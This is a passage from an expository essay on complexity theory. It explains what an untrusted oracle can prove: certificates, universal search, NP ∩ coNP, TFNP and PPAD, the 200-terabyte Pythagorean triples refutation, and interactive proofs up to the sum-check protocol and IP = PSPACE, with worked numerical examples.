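Joining 30 copies of the formula, each with its own variables, sharpens the estimate. If the original has N satisfying assignments, the combined formula has N³⁰. Taking the thirtieth root of an estimate of N³⁰ that is off by a factor of 8 gives an estimate of N that is off by about 7%. An exact count seems much harder to get. Even the estimate depends on the oracle being correct when it replies that no satisfying assignments are left.

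### Which question is worth asking?

Most of these methods need many questions. Someone with only one question for Aaronson's genie has to choose. Let p be the probability that suitable evidence exists, C the value of having it, and N the value of learning that there is none. The expected value of asking is then

p × C + (1 − p) × N.

Here are two questions from Aaronson's list, with invented numbers:

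| Question | p | C | N | Value if you trust a "no" | Value if you don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the remains of Flight 370? | 0.90 | 100 | 5 | 90.5 | 90 |
| Where should radio telescopes point to find extraterrestrial life? | 0.05 | 1,000 | 60 | 107 | 50 |

The telescope question is the better choice only if you trust the genie. More than half of its value comes from the likely "no", which would save astronomers a long and hopeless search. If the genie might be withholding evidence, a "no" is worth nothing and the aircraft question is better. On these figures, the telescope question is better when p is above about 3% for someone who trusts the genie, or above 9% for someone who doesn't.

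A commenter called Malcolm advised asking a question whose answer is almost certainly "yes", in order to get the certificate, the evidence of up to 1,000 characters that the genie gives with a "yes". In a binary search, by contrast, each reply gives at most one bit, and the best question is one that you think equally likely to get either answer.

C should include only what the evidence adds beyond what people would find anyway. Lou Scheffer argued in the same discussion that a genie might advance science and mathematics by only about 50 years, because checking a discovery requires much of the technology needed to make it. In 1900 the genie could have described the helical structure of DNA, which scientists found in 1953, but the X-ray methods needed to confirm it date from 1912 onwards. He recommended asking for things that people could find with simple tools but only after an enormous search,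 such as where to dig for ancient records.

C has also fallen for many mathematical questions since 2018. One of the first commenters wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Axios reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician unveiled a proof made with help from the company's AI system Claude. That month Lance Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, on the blog *Computational Complexity*, that we are running out of real-world problems that still need P = NP. He asked what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that other methods can't already do. P versus NP is still open, so the sketch of a solution that Aaronson wanted in 2018 would be as valuable now as it was then.

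### What fits into 1,000 characters?

The genie's limit of 1,000 characters is ample for a location but very tight for almost anything else. Five yes/no questions are enough to identify each character from the 32 letters and punctuation marks allowed, so a full answer gives no more information than the answers to 5,000 such questions. Ernest Davis, a commenter who had asked for fusion reactor blueprints and one of Sophocles' lost plays, conceded that he had overlooked the limit.

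Aaronson himself asked for a sketch from which experts would have a good chance of working out a full solution to P versus NP. Such a sketch is a certificate if a fixed procedure can expand it into a proof in polynomial time, because the verifier can do the expansion and check the result. Usually, though, the experts would have to find the missing steps themselves. The certificate is then the proof they finally write, and the genie has only helped them find it.

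When experts must expand a hint into a proof, the procedure is still sound, because they check the finished proof and so a bad hint can't make them accept a false theorem. But it is no longer complete, because a good hint may fail if nobody manages to fill in the details. The experts then can't tell whether the hint was bad or they missed something. Scheffer called asking for such a hint a gamble, but a reasonable one, since he had seen an overview of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took roughly 1,000 characters. He wanted to ask for a similar sketch of how consciousness arises. Aaronson replied that in mathematics there is at least a mechanical way to check the expanded version.

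Another commenter, b_jonas, was less hopeful. He said that he couldn't reconstruct a proof from such a hint, and that experts, who already ignore most claimed solutions to P versus NP, would have no reason to try. So he jokingly proposed first asking the genie for an English text that three standard cryptographic functions all turn into a string of zeros. Anyone could check the text, and producing it would be remarkable enough that people would take the genie's next message seriously. A researcher might then spend fifteen years on the hint. Someone deciding whether to spend that long on a hint has to care a great deal about its source, which doesn't matter for a certificate such as a complete proof.

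### Levin's universal search

The genie could give a hint that needs no experts by describing a short, fast program that prints the certificate. In 1973 Levin showed that, in principle, you can do without the genie by trying all the programs yourself.

His method, universal search, works on any problem whose solutions a program can check. It uses the same kind of programming language as for Omega, with |P| again the length of program P in bits. In each round i, it runs every program P of at most i bits from the start for 2^(i−|P|) steps, including the time needed to check P's output. It stops as soon as an output passes the check.

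The shares 2^(−|P|) add up to at most 1, so round i takes at most 2^i steps. Suppose that some program P finds and checks a solution in T steps. The search succeeds at the latest in the first round that gives P at least T steps, and all the rounds up to then take fewer than

4 × 2^|P| × T

steps, ignoring the cost of switching between programs. The factor 4 × 2^|P| does not depend on the size of the problem. So for any search problem with checkable answers, this one explicit procedure is within a constant factor of the fastest program, once you include the cost of checking.

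The constant makes it useless. If the best program is only 100 bits long and takes a microsecond, the bound is about 10¹⁷ years, millions of times the age of the universe. Useful programs are generally much longer, and every extra bit doubles the bound.

Still, universal search matches the speed of algorithms that nobody has discovered yet, up to a constant factor. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables per bracket, that takes about 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n / √(log n) steps for n variables. If the proof is right, the algorithm refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that the exponent must grow in proportion to n. Running it after fixing each variable in turn would also find a satisfying assignment whenever there is one. Universal search would then have matched that method, up to a constant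 factor, since 1973.

OpenAI's algorithm isn't practical either. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent for a million variables would be about 967,000. *Computational Complexity* reports that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the SAT solvers now in use.

If P = NP, universal search, an algorithm known since 1973, already finds certificates in polynomial time for every NP question whose answer is "yes". This would hold even if the proof that P = NP gave no algorithm, but universal search would be too slow to use in practice. *The P versus NP Problem* (2022), the official description of the million-dollar prize problem, says that a constructive proof could have stunning practical consequences.

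This limits how much advantage a source of checkable answers can gain by hiding its method. If it uses a secret program P, outsiders can match its speed to within a factor of about 2^|P| without learning P. Revealing P would save them that factor, which is why a hint of a few hundred bits can help more than any realistic amount of computing power. But the search works only because it can check each answer and stop at a correct one. Without a check, countless programs would print answers, and you couldn't tell which were correct.

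## When can a "no" be checked as well as a "yes"?

An NP oracle's "yes" leads to a certificate, but its "no" does not. Aaronson's genie gives no answer when it has no evidence to show.

Malcolm, a commenter on Aaronson's post, thought the genie's silence entirely unhelpful, but Aaronson replied that there might be no other way to learn that no evidence exists. Ernest Davis had suggested asking for the smallest counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. He reasoned that if the genie stayed silent, any counterexample would have to be greater than about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because a smaller one would fit into 1,000 characters.

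Lou Scheffer then pointed out that silence is ambiguous even if the genie is honest. There may be no evidence, or there may be evidence that the questioner couldn't understand, like the proof about π that would have baffled Archimedes. But for some questions, there can be evidence for a "no" too.

### Questions with evidence for both answers

The class NP ∩ coNP contains the yes/no questions that have one kind of certificate for "yes" and another for "no", both of which a verifier can check in polynomial time. One example is whether King Arthur can marry off all his knights. A list of 150 suitable couples would prove that he can, and Merlin proves that he can't by pointing to 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies.

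Each of these questions has a certificate for either "yes" or "no". If a source produces neither, you know it has failed to answer, so its silence doesn't count as a "no".

The question "Does N have a factor greater than 1 and no greater than k?" also belongs to NP ∩ coNP. A complete list of N's prime factors proves either answer, because you can multiply them together and compare the smallest with k. Cole's two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 show that the answer is "yes" if k is 200 million and "no" if k is 100 million. The "no" depends on both factors being prime, because if 193,707,721 were a product of smaller numbers, 2⁶⁷ − 1 would have a factor below 100 million that Cole's list doesn't show.

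Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. For a prime n, it consists of a suitable number a and the prime factors of n − 1. The verifier checks two things:

- aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n;
- a^((n−1)/q) does not leave remainder 1 for any prime q that divides n − 1.

For n = 31 and a = 3, n − 1 = 30 = 2 × 3 × 5. Dividing 3³⁰ by 31 leaves 1, while 3¹⁵, 3¹⁰ and 3⁶ leave 30, 25 and 16. The first 30 powers of 3 therefore all leave different remainders, so they leave every remainder from 1 to 30. None of these powers shares a factor with 31, so none of the remainders does either, and 31 must be prime.

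A full certificate also has to prove in the same way that 2, 3 and 5 are prime. Pratt showed that it stays short even for very large primes. With the polynomial-time test from 2002, a verifier can test the factors directly, so the list alone is enough.

Both answers to the factoring question are easy to check, although nobody knows a fast way to find the list of prime factors. Theorists don't know whether P and NP ∩ coNP are the same class. "Is N prime?" has had known certificates for both answers since 1975, but nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for it until 2002. Factoring may also turn out to have a polynomial-time algorithm, or it may be hard.

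### Edmonds's supervisor

Jack Edmonds described this kind of evidence in *Minimum Partition of a Matroid Into Independent Subsets* (1965), several years before Cook and Levin's work on NP. He imagined a supervisor who tells an assistant to find the best solution to a problem and to bring back information with which the supervisor can easily verify that no better solution exists. Edmonds called a theorem that guarantees such information a "good characterization". He distinguished it from a good algorithm, since the assistant "might have to kill himself with work" to find the information.

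Suppose that five towns have a road between every two of them, ten roads in all. The supervisor wants to divide the roads among as few repair crews as possible, and no crew's roads may form a loop. The assistant proposes three crews:

- one takes the route 1–2–3–4–5;
- one takes 1–3–5–2–4;
- one takes 4–1–5.

The supervisor can see that these routes cover all ten roads and that none of them contains a loop. To show that two crews aren't enough, the assistant points out that any set of more than four roads among five towns must contain a loop, so two crews could look after at most eight of the ten.

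Edmonds proved that an argument like this always exists. If k crews aren't enough, some set of roads is more than k times as large as its largest loop-free part, and the assistant can present that set. His theorem also covers other structures, such as the columns of a matrix, and its proof gives an efficient algorithm for them.

He had no good characterization for the problem of colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that linked points differ. Karp later showed that the yes/no version is NP-complete, so a good characterization would prove that NP = coNP. Helsgaun's tour of Sweden presents the same difficulty, since nobody knows a form of short evidence that would always show that a tour is the shortest.

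### The value of a game

In a zero-sum game, one player wins what the other loses. Here Row chooses a row, Column chooses a column, and Column pays Row the amount shown:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −2 | 4 |

If Row always chose Top, Column would choose Right and win 1 each time, so Row does better by choosing at random. Suppose a source claims that the game is worth exactly 1 to Row on average. As evidence, it supplies a mixture for each player, in which Row chooses Top with probability 0.6 and Bottom with probability 0.4, and Column chooses Left and Right with probability 0.5 each.

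Row's mixture earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1 against Left and 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 = 1 against Right, so Row averages 1 whatever Column does. Top earns (3 − 1)/2 = 1 against Column's mixture and Bottom earns (−2 + 4)/2 = 1, so Row can't average more than 1 against it. Together the two mixtures prove that the value of the game is 1.

Row's mixture certifies a "yes" to the question "Is the value at least v?" when v is 1 or less, and Column's certifies a "no" when v is greater than 1. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a pair of mixtures like this, where the lowest average payoff to Row that Row's mixture guarantees equals the highest that Column's allows.

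Imperfect mixtures are still useful. If the source had given Row an equal mixture of Top and Bottom, Row would average 0.5 against Left and 1.5 against Right. Together with Column's mixture, this would prove that the value lies between 0.5 and 1.

### Searches that always succeed

Some search problems have a checkable solution for every input. These make up the class TFNP, which Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou studied in a 1991 paper. Beame, Cook and colleagues (1995), in *The Relative Complexity of NP Search Problems*, define it through a relation R(x, y), meaning "y is a solution for x". A problem is in TFNP if:

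- an algorithm can check R(x, y) in polynomial time;
- solutions are at most polynomially longer than x;
- every x has at least one solution.

*Total NP Functions I* (Buss, 2012) shows that every question in NP ∩ coNP gives rise to a problem in TFNP, which is to find a certificate for whichever answer is correct. Such a certificate always exists. If polynomial-time algorithms could solve every problem in TFNP, they could therefore answer every question in NP ∩ coNP. They could also factor numbers, as *The Complexity of the Parity Argument* (Papadimitriou, 1994) notes.

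The reverse, turning a TFNP problem into yes/no questions, is harder. If x has only one solution, you can ask whether the solution's third bit is 1, and the solution proves the answer. If x has several solutions, they may differ in the third bit. You could ask whether any solution has a 1 there, but a "no" might have no certificate. Beame and colleagues proved that, when all algorithms share a certain kind of oracle, some TFNP problems aren't equivalent to any yes/no question. Proving this without an oracle would imply that P ≠ NP.

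Theorists believe that TFNP has no complete problem, according to *Total Search Problems in ZPP* (2025). Beame and colleagues explain that the reasons why solutions exist seem as diverse as mathematics itself. Papadimitriou and others therefore sorted many TFNP problems by the kind of argument that guarantees a solution:

| Class | Why there must be a solution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PPP | If there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons share a hole | Given a prime p and enough numbers, find two different sets of them whose products leave the same remainder on division by p |
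| PLS | Any finite set of numbers has a smallest member | Find a round trip that you can't shorten by exchanging two of its links for two others |
| PPA | Every network has an even number of points with an odd number of links | Given a round trip through all the points of a network with three links at each point, find a different one |
| PPAD | If one point has unequal numbers of arrows in and out, so does another | Find a Nash equilibrium |

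One instance of the PPP example uses p = 13 and the numbers 2, 3, 7 and 8. These numbers form 15 non-empty sets, but the sets' products can leave only 12 different remainders when divided by 13, so at least two sets must have products with the same remainder. For example, 2 × 8 = 16 leaves the same remainder as 3. Beame and colleagues note that, for large primes, finding such a pair is at least as hard as the discrete logarithm problem, on which many codes rely.

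The PLS example doesn't require the shortest tour. A computer could check a proposed tour of Helsgaun's 24,978 places by trying about 312 million pairs of links.

### Finding a Nash equilibrium

In most games, one player's gain needn't be the other's loss. Suppose Row's payoffs stay the same but Column's change. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's:

| | Left | Right |
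|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Bottom | −2, 3 | 4, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of mixtures from which no player can gain by switching alone. Here both players should choose each option with probability 0.5. Row then averages 1 from either row, and Column averages 1.5 from either column, so neither can gain by switching. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium.

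Row's old mixture of 0.6 and 0.4 no longer gives an equilibrium, because Column now averages 1.2 from Left and 1.6 from Right against it. Column's old mixture, which chooses them equally often, earns 1.4, so Column could gain 0.2 by always choosing Right. The old pair of mixtures is therefore an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.2. Some games with three or more players have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, so theorists work with approximate equilibria, which they can write down and check.

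Finding an equilibrium can be much harder. In a two-player game, if you know which options each player uses, you can find the probabilities by solving linear equations and inequalities. But if each player has 50 options, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try.

A problem about a network of arrows illustrates how hard such problems might be. Each point in the network has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Following the arrows always works, because the path eventually runs out of new points and can't return to one it has already visited, which would need an extra arrow in.

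The path can be too long to follow. Its points are strings of n bits, and a short program computes each point's neighbours, so with n = 100 the path could have up to about 10³⁰ points. Checking whether a point is an answer only requires looking at that point's neighbours. PPAD consists of the TFNP problems that translate into this problem in polynomial time.

In the mid-2000s Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an approximate equilibrium in a game with three or more players is PPAD-complete, which means that every problem in PPAD can be translated into it. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon proved the same for two players. A fast method of finding equilibria would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly, including the one with the long path.

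Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time, but cryptography provides some evidence that they can't. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) calls polynomial-time algorithms for these problems unlikely and cites hardness results that rest on cryptographic assumptions. In *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (November 2026), Fleming, Göös and colleagues assume that every algorithm can look up values of the same random function. They then construct PPAD problems that any algorithm will almost certainly fail to solve with polynomially many look-ups. It is still unknown whether standard cryptographic assumptions can replace the random function.

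### Why these problems are probably not NP-hard

PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness, so it would be natural to look for a proof that finding equilibria is NP-hard. But Megiddo and Papadimitriou showed that an NP-hard problem in TFNP would imply NP = coNP. The short proof in the University of Oxford's *Computational Complexity; slides 15, HT 2022* (2022) works for any TFNP problem. Applied to equilibria, it goes like this:

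1. Suppose you could translate any formula into a game, and any equilibrium of that game back into a satisfying assignment whenever the formula has one.
2. Take a formula with no satisfying assignment. Its game still has an equilibrium, because every game does.
3. A verifier who receives this equilibrium can check it, translate it back, and see that the result doesn't satisfy the formula.
4. If the formula had a satisfying assignment, the translation would have produced one. The equilibrium is therefore a certificate that there is none.

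If every "no" to SAT had a short certificate, so would every "no" to an NP question, because every NP question translates into SAT. NP would then equal coNP.

The argument depends on the guarantee that a solution exists. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a stated payoff. Such an equilibrium may not exist, and there is no known short certificate for a "no" answer.

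### A "no" of 200 terabytes

Some formulas do have short proofs that nothing satisfies them. Take the formula from the discussion of SAT and add the bracket (¬x₃):

(x₁ ∨ x₂)(¬x₁ ∨ x₃)(¬x₂ ∨ x₃)(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)(¬x₃).

The first two brackets imply (x₂ ∨ x₃), because x₂ must be true if x₁ is false and x₃ must be true if x₁ is true. Combining this with the third bracket gives x₃, which contradicts the last bracket. This method, called resolution, can refute every unsatisfiable formula, but for some families of formulas the number of steps grows exponentially.

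A problem about Pythagorean triples shows how large a refutation can become. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether you can colour all the positive whole numbers red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that you can't in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

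A computer can check a colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in about a second. To rule out every colouring up to 7,825, the researchers wrote the problem as a formula with one variable per number and two brackets per triple, which together require the triple to contain both colours. They split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores.

The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Reading it at 25 characters a second without a break would take about 250,000 years. Heule and his colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time. Checking it takes another 16,000 hours. The total of 29,000 hours is not much less than the 35,000 or so it took to find the original solution, so checking this "no" takes almost as much work as finding it.

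The last step is easy to follow. Once you fix the colour of one number, 2,520, thousands of others have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. In particular, 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

so either colour for 7,825 would complete a triple. The hard part is proving that no valid colouring gives those four numbers any other pattern of colours.

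People who can't read the proof have to trust the program that checks it. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, reduced what readers have to take on trust. They rewrote the proof in a more detailed format, which made it 389 terabytes long but left the checker less to do. They then proved in Coq that their checking method is correct and ran the resulting program on all million cases, which took 2,608 days of processor time. Readers still need to know that the formula correctly expresses the problem about triples, but the program that Heule and his colleagues used to write it has only 19 lines.

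Heule and colleagues ask whether their theorem has a proof that people can read. It might, even if NP and coNP are different. That difference would mean that not all unsatisfiable formulas have short written proofs, but the one behind their theorem still could. It would also leave open interactive proofs, in which a prover establishes a "no" by answering a verifier's questions.

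## What can an untrusted oracle prove by answering questions in turn?

Someone writing a proof has to answer in advance every question a reader might ask. A lecturer has an easier job, because students can interrupt when they don't follow a step. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) used this comparison to introduce interactive proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They wrote that NP deals with proofs that can be "written down in a book", and they wanted a theory of proofs that can be "explained in class". Babai independently proposed his Arthur–Merlin games at about the same time.

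In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier exchange messages about a question x. As before, the prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier has only polynomial time, here for the whole conversation, but the verifier can now toss coins. Let L again be the set of questions whose answer is "yes". Then L has an interactive proof if there is a verifier V such that:

- if x is in L, some prover gets V to accept with probability at least 2/3 (completeness);
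- if x is not in L, no prover gets V to accept with probability greater than 1/3 (soundness).

IP is the class of all such L. The exact thresholds don't matter much, because V can hold many separate conversations and go with the majority. With 100 conversations, the chance of a wrong verdict is below one in a thousand, and further conversations reduce it exponentially. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, note that the verifier only needs to trust that its own coins are random, and doesn't need to trust the prover or know how the prover works.

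### Proving that two graphs are different

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that a prover can establish, by answering a verifier's questions, that no relabelling turns one graph into another, a claim with no obvious short certificate.

Suppose graph A is a ring of six points and graph B is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six links, with two links at each point, so simple counts don't tell them apart. The conversation goes like this:

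1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B, relabels its points at random, and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover replies with the graph that it thinks the verifier chose.
3. The verifier rejects if the reply is wrong, and otherwise starts again with a new coin toss and a new relabelling.

If the verifier sends the links 1–4, 4–2, 2–6, 6–3, 3–5 and 5–1, the prover can see that they form a single ring and answers "A". Because the graphs really are different, an honest prover is right every time. (With six points the verifier could see this too, but it knows no polynomial-time method for large graphs.)

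If the prover is lying and both graphs are rings, any relabelled ring is equally likely to have come from either one, so the message contains no information about the coin. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and it passes all k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. After twenty rounds, that probability is less than one in a million.

The verifier has to keep its coin toss secret here, since a liar who saw it would always give the right answer. But Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later proved that any claim with an interactive proof also has one in which the verifier reveals every toss, with at most two extra messages.

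This problem, called graph non-isomorphism, is still not known to be in NP, but it may not be very hard. In November 2015 Aaronson reported that Babai was claiming a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for a more general problem. Quasipolynomial time is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

### Why coins and conversation are both needed

If the verifier uses no randomness, interaction adds nothing to NP. The prover could predict all of the verifier's questions and write out the whole conversation in advance. That transcript would be an ordinary NP certificate, because the verifier could check that it would have asked those questions and accepted those answers.

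If the prover sends only one message and the verifier then tosses coins to check it, the coins seem to add little to what can be proved. The problems with such proofs form a class called MA, which lies low in the polynomial hierarchy. Babai calls these proofs "publishable" because a reader can toss the coins years later without the prover's help.

A few rounds of conversation don't seem to be enough for coNP either. Babai showed that any fixed number of messages can prove no more than two can. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos then showed that if two messages were enough for every question in coNP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which most theorists doubt. Until 1989 they also doubted that longer conversations would help. Lance Fortnow recalls in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that he and Sipser had conjectured that some questions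 in coNP have no interactive proof.

### Sum-check, worked in full

The protocol that proved them wrong lets a prover establish how many assignments satisfy a formula. The first step is to turn the formula into arithmetic. Replace "not x" by 1 − x and "x and y" by xy, and it follows that "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The formula x₁ ∨ x₂ therefore becomes

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

When both variables are 0 or 1, g is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. The number of satisfying assignments is therefore

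g(0, 0) + g(0, 1) + g(1, 0) + g(1, 1) = 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

Adding four numbers is easy, but the sum for a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ terms. The sum-check protocol lets the verifier avoid adding them up by evaluating g at a single random point, where the variables can take values other than 0 and 1. These values have no meaning in logic, but g can still be computed from them. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder on division by 97 counts, and −35 and 62 are the same number.

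Here the prover claims that three assignments satisfy x₁ ∨ x₂:

1. The prover sends the polynomial x + 1 and claims that it equals g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and announces it. Since x + 1 is 6 when x = 5, the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
3. The prover sends 5 − 4x and claims that it equals g(5, x). The verifier checks the values at 0 and 1 again: 5 + 1 = 6.
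4. The verifier picks another random number, say 10. Since 5 − 4x is −35 when x = 10, the prover's claim is now that g(5, 10) = −35.
5. The verifier works this out without help: 5 + 10 − 50 = −35. It accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims four. The values of its first polynomial at 0 and 1 must add up to 4, so it can't send the true one, x + 1. It might send 2x + 1, since 1 + 3 = 4. When the verifier picks 5, this gives 11 instead of the true value, 6. The prover must now defend a second false claim, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 11, and might send x + 5, since 5 + 6 = 11. When the verifier picks 10, this gives 15. But g(5, 10) is −35, or 62 modulo 97, so the verifier rejects.

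The liar goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick a number at which a false polynomial agrees with the true one. The verifier accepts only polynomials of the form ax + b, and because 97 is prime, two different ones agree for at most one value of x. The liar therefore has at most a 1/97 chance of going undetected in each round, and at most 2/97, about 2%, overall.

The extra numbers make the lie much easier to find, because a polynomial that is wrong at 0 or 1 is also wrong almost everywhere else. If the verifier could only use 0 and 1, a prover who claimed four assignments could correctly say that one has x₁ = 0 and falsely say that three have x₁ = 1. A verifier who checked one of these two claims at random would miss the lie half the time. With 100 variables, the prover could confine the lie to one of the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, where the verifier would almost never look.

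A larger prime makes the liar's chances negligible. In general, the polynomials have degree at most the length of the formula, and Babai shows that a liar escapes with probability less than

(length of the formula × number of variables) / p,

where p is the prime. For a formula of length 1,000 with 100 variables and a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰, this is less than 1 in 10²⁵. The prime has to be greater than any possible count, because modulo 97 a claim of three satisfying assignments would look the same as a claim of 100. The whole conversation takes 100 rounds, and the verifier evaluates the formula's polynomial only once.

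### Merlin's way out of the cave

To prove that no assignment satisfies a formula, the prover shows that the number of satisfying assignments is 0. Every coNP question translates into a question of this kind, so every question in coNP has an interactive proof. The unsatisfiability of the formula about Pythagorean triples, whose written refutation took up 200 terabytes, therefore has one too. The formula has one variable for each number up to 7,825, so sum-check would need 7,825 rounds. Nobody could run this in practice, because the obvious method requires the prover to add up 2⁷⁸²⁵ terms.

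*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) gives the original protocol, which proves the value of a different count, called the permanent. Suppose a table has a row for each of Arthur's knights and a column for each lady, with a 1 where the two like each other and a 0 everywhere else. The permanent is the number of ways to marry everyone off in couples who like each other.

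The prover states the permanent, and the verifier reduces that claim to claims about smaller and smaller tables. If the prover states the permanents of two tables A and B and at least one is wrong, the verifier can turn them into a single claim that is almost certainly wrong. To do this, the verifier asks for the permanent of (1 − z)A + zB as a polynomial in z, then evaluates it at a random z. A prover who lied at the start almost certainly has to keep lying until the table has only one number, when the lie is obvious.

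Lund and colleagues credit the version for formulas to Babai and Fortnow, and to Adi Shamir. With either version, an oracle can prove the answer to any counting question about certificates. Seinosuke Toda had just shown that counting is at least as hard as any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so the whole hierarchy has interactive proofs.

Fortnow announced the result by e-mail on 13 December 1989. In Babai's fable, Merlin receives the e-mail after centuries in a cave. He turns the problem of seating the knights into a table with 103,680,300 rows, whose permanent is a known multiple of the number of peaceful seatings. He then writes to Arthur, asks him to have his dice ready, and offers to convince him that the permanent is zero, with a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of error. Merlin can finally prove that he was right that the knights cannot be seated peacefully at the Round Table.

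### Proving who wins a game

On 26 December, thirteen days after Fortnow's e-mail, Shamir announced that IP = PSPACE. According to the abstract of *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990), a verifier can check in polynomial time exactly the proofs that a prover can generate with polynomial memory.

Board games illustrate what this adds. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on empty cells, and the stones never move. From a position with 40 empty cells, the game lasts at most 40 more moves, but the players could fill the board in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ different orders.

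Suppose a much stronger player says that White can always win from some position. It could beat us a hundred times as White, but that would only show that we can't beat it, because Black might still have a defence that we missed.

The claim "White can win" means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on. Theorists knew that deciding whether such statements are true, with as many alternations as there are moves, is PSPACE-complete. Shamir's proof turns the statements into arithmetic by adding over White's choices and multiplying over Black's.

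Take a tiny game in which White chooses x₁ to be 0 or 1, Black then chooses x₂, and White wins if x₁ ∨ x₂ is true. The arithmetic gives

g(0, 0) × g(0, 1) + g(1, 0) × g(1, 1) = 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.

A product is 0 if Black has a reply that beats White's choice, and the sum is 0 only if Black has such a reply to every choice. Here the total isn't 0, so White can win by choosing x₁ = 1.

The prover can establish this total in almost the same way as before. It first sends the polynomial x, which equals g(x, 0) × g(x, 1), and the verifier checks that 0 + 1 = 1. If the verifier picks 5, the prover must show that g(5, 0) × g(5, 1) = 5. It sends 5 − 4x again, and the verifier multiplies the values at 0 and 1 instead of adding them: 5 × 1 = 5. The last step is the same as in the sum-check example.

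Longer games create two difficulties:

- Each multiplication can double the degree of the polynomials, so after 100 moves by Black the prover might have to send about 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. Shamir avoided this by renaming variables so that none goes through more than two multiplications. Shen later found a simpler way, which uses the fact that 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Replacing x² by x therefore changes nothing at 0 and 1, and the prover can show in extra rounds that it has made these replacements correctly.
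- The total can have exponentially many digits. The prover therefore names a prime of manageable length that doesn't divide it, with a certificate that the number is prime, and both sides work modulo that prime. A liar can't exploit this choice, because if White can't win, the total is 0 modulo every prime.

With these changes, the stronger player could convince us that White wins, and the number of rounds of questions would grow only polynomially with the size of the board. We would see almost none of the possible lines of play and might still not know which move to make. If Black had a defence, the stronger player could prove that too, because an algorithm that decides a question with polynomial memory also decides its opposite.

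### The limits of one prover

PSPACE is also the upper limit on what can be proved this way. *Lecture Notes 22* calls this the "easy" direction of Shamir's theorem. An algorithm with polynomial memory can calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. It goes through the possible conversations one at a time, reusing the same memory, and works back from the end of each. As it does so, it averages over the verifier's coin tosses and takes the prover's most convincing reply at each turn. If the result is at least 2/3, the claim is true.

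Anyone patient enough could therefore find the answer without the prover, as with the wizard who offers help with the busy beaver numbers. So a single prover cannot give interactive proofs for the halting problem, even with a halting oracle. If PSPACE and NEXP differ, as theorists expect, some problems in NEXP have no such proofs either.

Even within PSPACE, a verifier's confidence is statistical and hard to pass on to anyone else. In the conversation about graphs, the verifier could write a perfect record alone by tossing the coins, relabelling the graphs and filling in the right answers, so a reader of the record can't tell whether a prover took part. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about an earlier protocol, in which anyone can generate typical conversations without a prover.

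Sum-check also fails if the prover knows the verifier's random numbers in advance, although the verifier doesn't keep them secret once chosen. Suppose the two agree beforehand on 5 and 10. The prover falsely claims that four assignments satisfy x₁ ∨ x₂ and sends 44x + 77. Its values at 0 and 1 are 77 and 121, which add up to 198, or 4 modulo 97, as claimed. At 5 it equals 297, or 6 modulo 97, which is the correct value. The prover can then send 5 − 4x, as an honest prover would, and the false claim passes every check.

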